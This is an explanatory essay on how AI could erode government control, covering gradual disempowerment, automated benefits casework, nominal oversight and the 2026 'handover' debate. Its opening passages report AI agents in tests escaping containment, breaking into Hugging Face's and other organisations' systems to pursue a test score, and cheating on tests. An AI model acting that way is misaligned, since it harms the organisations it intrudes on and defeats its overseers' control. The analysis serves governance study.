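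Those measures could work on companies that sign contracts and answer letters, but not on a criminal with a copy on a rented server. American open models would be just as hard to recall as Chinese ones. The state would be left with indirect controls, such as watching who rents large amounts of computing power. Recalling open models would also take them away from defenders. In July, Hugging Face fought off the agents with help from a Chinese open model (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*).

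### How reassuring the outcome is

On a hopeful reading, the system worked. The victim caught the intruders within days, and OpenAI admitted responsibility the day after it traced them. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold, isolated its tests more strictly and extended its monitoring. It also found that the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT made a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test. Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. In September, OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing such behaviour. It has asked California to strengthen its AI safety law, SB 53, though it had earlier opposed a tougher bill, SB 1047.

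Some agents read the message board, decided that the others were doing something unethical and took no part. One group rejected a proposal to email the owner of a dataset using the hacked systems as cover.

On a less hopeful reading, the circumstances made the episode easier to contain. The agents were pursuing a test score, so they had little reason to stay in Hugging Face's systems or damage them. They also depended on OpenAI's computers, so the company could end the episode by stopping the tests. Agents with a broader aim, or with a copy of themselves running elsewhere, would have been much harder to stop. Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim because it was already using AI to defend itself. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that similar intrusions could easily have done more damage at less protected organisations. Many of the government systems that attackers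 reached that autumn had weaker protection than Hugging Face's.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, predicted in comments to Axios that securing test environments would be a "losing battle" if the agents' abilities grow while their motives stay the same. The low cheating rate of OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra in Gray Swan's tests is some evidence that developers can change those motives. But the same model took over the AI Security Institute's hardened network in every run, so an escape now would involve a more capable system than the July escape did.

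Both readings fit the facts. The hopeful one is right about OpenAI's response after 20 July and about the damage, which was small. The other matters more for governability, because at every stage governments relied on what others chose to do. Hugging Face called the FBI, OpenAI decided what to publish, and Transluce found the attempts on government sites in public web records. Most reforms so far are company policies, which companies can reverse, and the new state laws may still not cover an escape that does no harm.

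Voluntary disclosure also varies between companies. When KQED looked in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and Meta followed later. Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers had reported nothing similar by then. Those companies may have had no failures to report, but no government had a reliable way to check.

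## Handing government work over to AI

In 2026, governments learned what AI agents had done on outside networks mostly from companies and researchers. Officials could end up knowing as little about the AI in their own offices, even if every system followed its instructions and nobody attacked it.

Gradual disempowerment is a process in which people lose influence over their economy, culture and government because AI does the work that once made them necessary. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea as an alternative to predictions of a sudden AI takeover. So far, governments have given AI a lot of clerical work but few final decisions, so the later stages are still predictions.

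### Why states need their people

People influence a state deliberately when they vote, sue or protest. They also influence it by being useful, because states need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this usefulness matters more than voting, and that people overlook it because every state so far has needed them.

The argument draws on the historian Charles Tilly, who found that rulers' need for money and soldiers made states more responsive. A government that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police and must worry about an uprising.

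AI could reduce a state's need for its citizens in taxation, security and law. If a state takes 30% of wages, a training course that raises a worker's pay by $10,000 a year brings the treasury $3,000 a year. If AI does the job instead, the treasury taxes the AI's owners and gains nothing from training the worker. The government might still pay for the course to please voters, but it would no longer need the worker's taxes.

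Soldiers can refuse orders, as they have in failed coups, and a government cannot badly mistreat the population from which it recruits them. Automated forces would weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it starts. In law, officials and judges use discretion when they apply rigid rules. If AI drafted and interpreted laws, the laws could become so intricate that citizens would need their own AI to deal with them.

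Elections might continue while governments hand their work over to AI. In what Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment", crime and corruption fall and services improve, but voters' choices have less and less effect on what the state does. In "absolute disempowerment", the state no longer serves people at all, and they struggle to meet basic needs. The second outcome is much more speculative because it requires AI to do nearly all the work of the economy and the state.

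### How the pressures reinforce one another

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and for over a century about 60% of national income has gone to workers. Companies mostly make what people want because people earn money to spend. If AI did most of the work, more of that money would go to the AI's owners.

Companies would adopt AI to keep up with competitors and to save money, since software is cheap to copy and has no minimum wage. Workers would then have less reason to learn skills they expected AI to replace, which would speed up the shift to AI. In a simple model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, rising wages would not be a reliable sign that workers were safe.

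Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas that ruined the communities that held them have tended to disappear with those communities. AI systems could keep spreading such ideas even if no people believed them. They could also become people's main source of news, advice and company.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that an obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, would make people dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. Likewise, a government that protected citizens from AI propaganda would gain power over what they heard. AI companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying against limits.

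This shows that the remedies have drawbacks, but not that they must fail. Retired people in many democracies already rely on the state for most of their income, and politicians court them because they vote. The argument is stronger where elections do little to constrain the government, or where AI gives the government enough control over information and protest that it is unlikely to lose them.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, reach a similar conclusion by focusing on competition. They describe control passing to AI through a series of "small, apparently sensible decisions". AI first writes emails, then runs departments and supply chains too complicated for any person to manage. People lose the skills to take over again, and switching the systems off would endanger their livelihoods. An army could not give up its AI either, because its rivals would keep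 theirs.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare dependence on AI with reliance on power grids, which nobody can shut down without immense harm. But governments still regulate the companies that supply electricity. Dependence on a system becomes a loss of control when the system also makes decisions people can no longer check or change.

### From preparing files to deciding cases

An agency might start using AI to clear a backlog of disability claims. At first, the AI summarises each file, and a caseworker reads the medical evidence and decides. Once the summaries prove reliable, managers have the AI recommend decisions too. Later they let it approve simple claims by itself, then most claims, while the remaining staff handle appeals.

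Bullock and colleagues expect AI to push agencies towards "system-level" organisation. The term comes from a 2002 paper by the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, who described how software was replacing the judgement of officials who dealt with the public. Older software could do this only where the law could be reduced to fixed rules. Bullock and colleagues consider AI that performs at least as well as 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of tasks. Such AI could also exercise discretion, for example by deciding whether a claimant had a good excuse for missing a deadline, so the need for judgement would no longer limit how much an agency could automate.

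Staff who stop deciding cases may also become worse at checking them. The figures below are hypothetical and assume an office that handles 100,000 cases a year.

| AI's error rate | Share of errors staff catch | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 400 |
| 2% | 20% | 1,600 |
| 1% | 20% | 800 |
| 0.4% | 20% | 320 |

Halving the AI's error rate does not make up for this loss of skill, but cutting it to a fifth does. This calculation is based on the assumption that staff catch the same share of every kind of error. But if a faulty update or an intruder made the AI reject one group of claimants, staff might not notice for months.

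Returning to the old system also becomes more expensive. Suppose the office once had 1,000 caseworkers and now has 100. If quicker decisions have tripled the number of claims, the old system would need 3,000 caseworkers. The office would have to recruit and train 2,900 people, with few experienced colleagues left to teach them. Under the definition of governability used for states, a government has lost control when it cannot restore its ability to decide with the staff and money it has, even if it can still switch the AI off.

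*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) lists six things a government must be able to do with the digital systems it relies on. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the benefits office.

| Ability | What failure could look like |
|---|---|
| Use | Only a contractor can operate the system |
| Understand | Staff can read the AI's explanation but cannot tell whether it is the real reason |
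| Inspect | Auditors see only the supplier's own test results |
| Contest | Nobody has the expertise to dispute the supplier's claims |
| Enforce | The office cannot detect breaches of its own rules |
| Adapt | An update changes the decisions, but the checks stay the same |

A government can fail these tests before it deploys any AI system. If its buyers cannot specify what they need to inspect, or challenge a supplier's claims, the contract will probably not give them the power to do so. Engin and colleagues use bank regulation as a precedent. The Basel II rules made large banks disclose their risk models to regulators, who often could not judge whether the models worked. This weakness became obvious in the 2008 financial crisis.

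The paper also warns against "nominal oversight", in which a person formally reviews the AI's output without the ability or authority to reject it. An official who has to approve 240 recommendations in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. The paper proposes limiting delegation by keeping a "non-delegable core" of decisions for which an identifiable person must remain answerable, however good the AI becomes, because voters or courts can remove or punish an official but not a piece of software.

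Governments already delegate important decisions, such as setting interest rates, to experts whom most voters could not replace. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains that this works because elected politicians can monitor a central bank, judge its performance and take its powers back. With an AI far more capable than its overseers, all three could fail together, because each depends on auditors, courts and legislators understanding what the AI is doing. Rost is writing about superintelligence, so the argument applies only weakly to the AI governments use today.

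### Evidence from public offices

Governments' use of AI is growing quickly from a low base. The US Government Accountability Office found that 11 agencies reported 1,110 uses in 2024, nearly double the 571 reported in 2023. Uses of generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, rose from 32 to 282. These counts do not show how much the agencies let AI decide, because a transcription tool counts the same as a system that ranks benefit claims.

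In a British trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's AI assistant and estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated the same product separately and found no good evidence that it made staff more productive. Some governments have announced much larger roles for AI. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced an AI system called Diella as a "minister" for public contracts, though he remained legally responsible for it. The United Arab Emirates plans to go further by giving AI agents half of its federal operations.

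Research on whether officials defer to automated advice has mixed results. From 2014, Polish job centres used a simple scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could overrule the system, but the campaign group Panoptykon reported that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. The scores may usually have been right, or clerks may rarely have had the time or confidence to disagree.

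In contrast, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with more than 2,800 participants in total, and published the results in 2023. The third experiment used civil servants and had the same result, but it took place soon after a national scandal over a government algorithm, which may have made them more careful. A short experiment also cannot show how people behave after years of approving recommendations that are nearly always right.

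The clearest evidence that using AI can erode people's skills comes from medicine. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues examined experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, but in only 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so something else may explain part of the fall. No comparable study seems to have measured the skills of caseworkers or tax inspectors before and after they began using AI.

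### How far the oil comparison holds

States funded by oil money, which political scientists call rentier states, are the nearest existing example of governments that do not need their citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that low taxes give people less reason to take part in politics, while oil money lets rulers buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

Statistical studies disagree about how strong this effect is. In 2001 Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked individual countries from as early as 1800 and concluded in 2011 that growing oil income had not generally made them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to harm democracy only after governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s, because before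 then foreign companies had kept much of the profit. If they are right, AI's effect might also depend on whether AI profits reach the government.

Norway shows that the effect of oil wealth depends partly on when it arrives. The country was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it remains one. Many of the countries adopting AI fastest also have established courts, parties and newspapers, so comparing them with the Gulf monarchies may make their future look too bleak.

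In another way, the comparison may be too hopeful. Oil replaces taxes but not soldiers or officials, so an oil-rich ruler still has to keep many people content. When uprisings spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending on wages, housing and benefits. A ruler whose police and ministries ran on AI would have less reason to spend this way.

AI income also differs from oil income because AI companies, unlike oil fields, can move abroad. A country that imports its AI could lose income tax as its workers lost their jobs, while the profits went to companies elsewhere, leaving its government short of money instead of rich and independent. The comparison fits best where a government owns or can heavily tax successful AI companies, and has little relevance to most of the world.

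### Dependence on suppliers

A government that has replaced its staff with a company's AI is less able to reject a price rise or a change to the service. Engin and colleagues add that many states also have to choose which great power's data and computing systems to rely on, so a foreign government may gain influence too.

A dispute in 2026 tested whether the US defence department or Anthropic held more power. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, under terms that prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" within three days, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the later court opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic refused. Hegseth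 declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had relied on two separate laws. In August a federal judge in California found one designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. That designation also restricts defence contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

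On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree, but it had not done so by 20 November.

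The state has shown that it can shut out a supplier, and the ruling in Washington leaves that power in place for now. But the government did not get Claude on the terms it wanted, and the 180-day deadline suggests that the models could not be removed quickly. The department was in a strong position because other American companies sold similar models. It would have had much less power against the only company with a model it needed, and a small country with no AI companies would have even less.

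The case also suggests that a government's dependence on suppliers can benefit citizens, since Anthropic's terms prohibited uses that many people would want to prevent. But if citizens rely on a company's contract to protect them from surveillance, they depend on executives they did not elect, who could change the terms.

### What could slow or reverse the process

Slow adoption is the simplest reason to doubt that control will lapse soon. Bullock and colleagues list old computer systems, employers' restrictions, shortages of skilled staff and public distrust among the obstacles to adoption. They describe an experiment in which AI helped more than 750 management consultants complete 12.2% more tasks on average, but made their work worse on tasks beyond its abilities. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the theory, points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted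 technological progress. That assumption has held up well so far, so slow adoption is more likely to delay the process than to prevent it.

Courts and voters have already forced governments to abandon automated systems. Poland's constitutional court ruled against the legal basis of the job-centre scores in 2018, and the government dropped them in 2019. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which used simple calculations rather than modern AI, wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people on benefits. The government dropped the method in 2019 after a legal challenge and later promised refunds. The Dutch tax authority, which had used an algorithm to select cases for checking, falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

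These cases are good evidence that democracies can reverse automation. But the systems harmed people who could complain, and the agencies still had staff who could do the work. Voters would have less reason to object to AI that made few obvious mistakes, even if it slowly took over government decisions.

Delegation can also improve government. A caseworker with fewer forms to process has more time for difficult cases, and claimants may get an answer in hours instead of months. Engin and colleagues argue that a government also fails people when it refuses to use a system that would clearly help them.

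An agency can keep some of its staff's skill without giving up these benefits. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of autopilot could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft in trouble. A benefits office could have staff decide a random 5% of claims without seeing the AI's answer. That would keep them in practice and show where they and the AI disagreed. The practice would cost money every year, so managers would be tempted to cut it when nothing had gone wrong.

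Such measures protect an office, but not the wider bargain between a state and its people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy and of major decisions so that governments can notice the change, but they concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should deliberately hand control to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and also cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said people would want AI to take over decisions in "life-critical,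 safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and now leads AI at Meta, wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable rather than good.

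Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that "legitimate democratic processes" should continue to govern AI, and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. According to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei also accused rivals of using phrases about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) observed that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

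Some critics were unconvinced by either side. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from clearer statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies know that a handover is unpopular but have no better plan, and that the only real alternative is not to build superintelligence. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed something in between in *People must remain in control of the future*, where it said it wanted to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

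All these companies sell AI that takes over human work, so their statements are weak evidence of what they will do. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is reasonable for a car but harder to apply in a ministry, where governing consists largely of tasks such as assessing claims, choosing whom to audit and drafting rules. A government could hand these tasks to AI one at a time without ever holding a vote on whether AI should govern.
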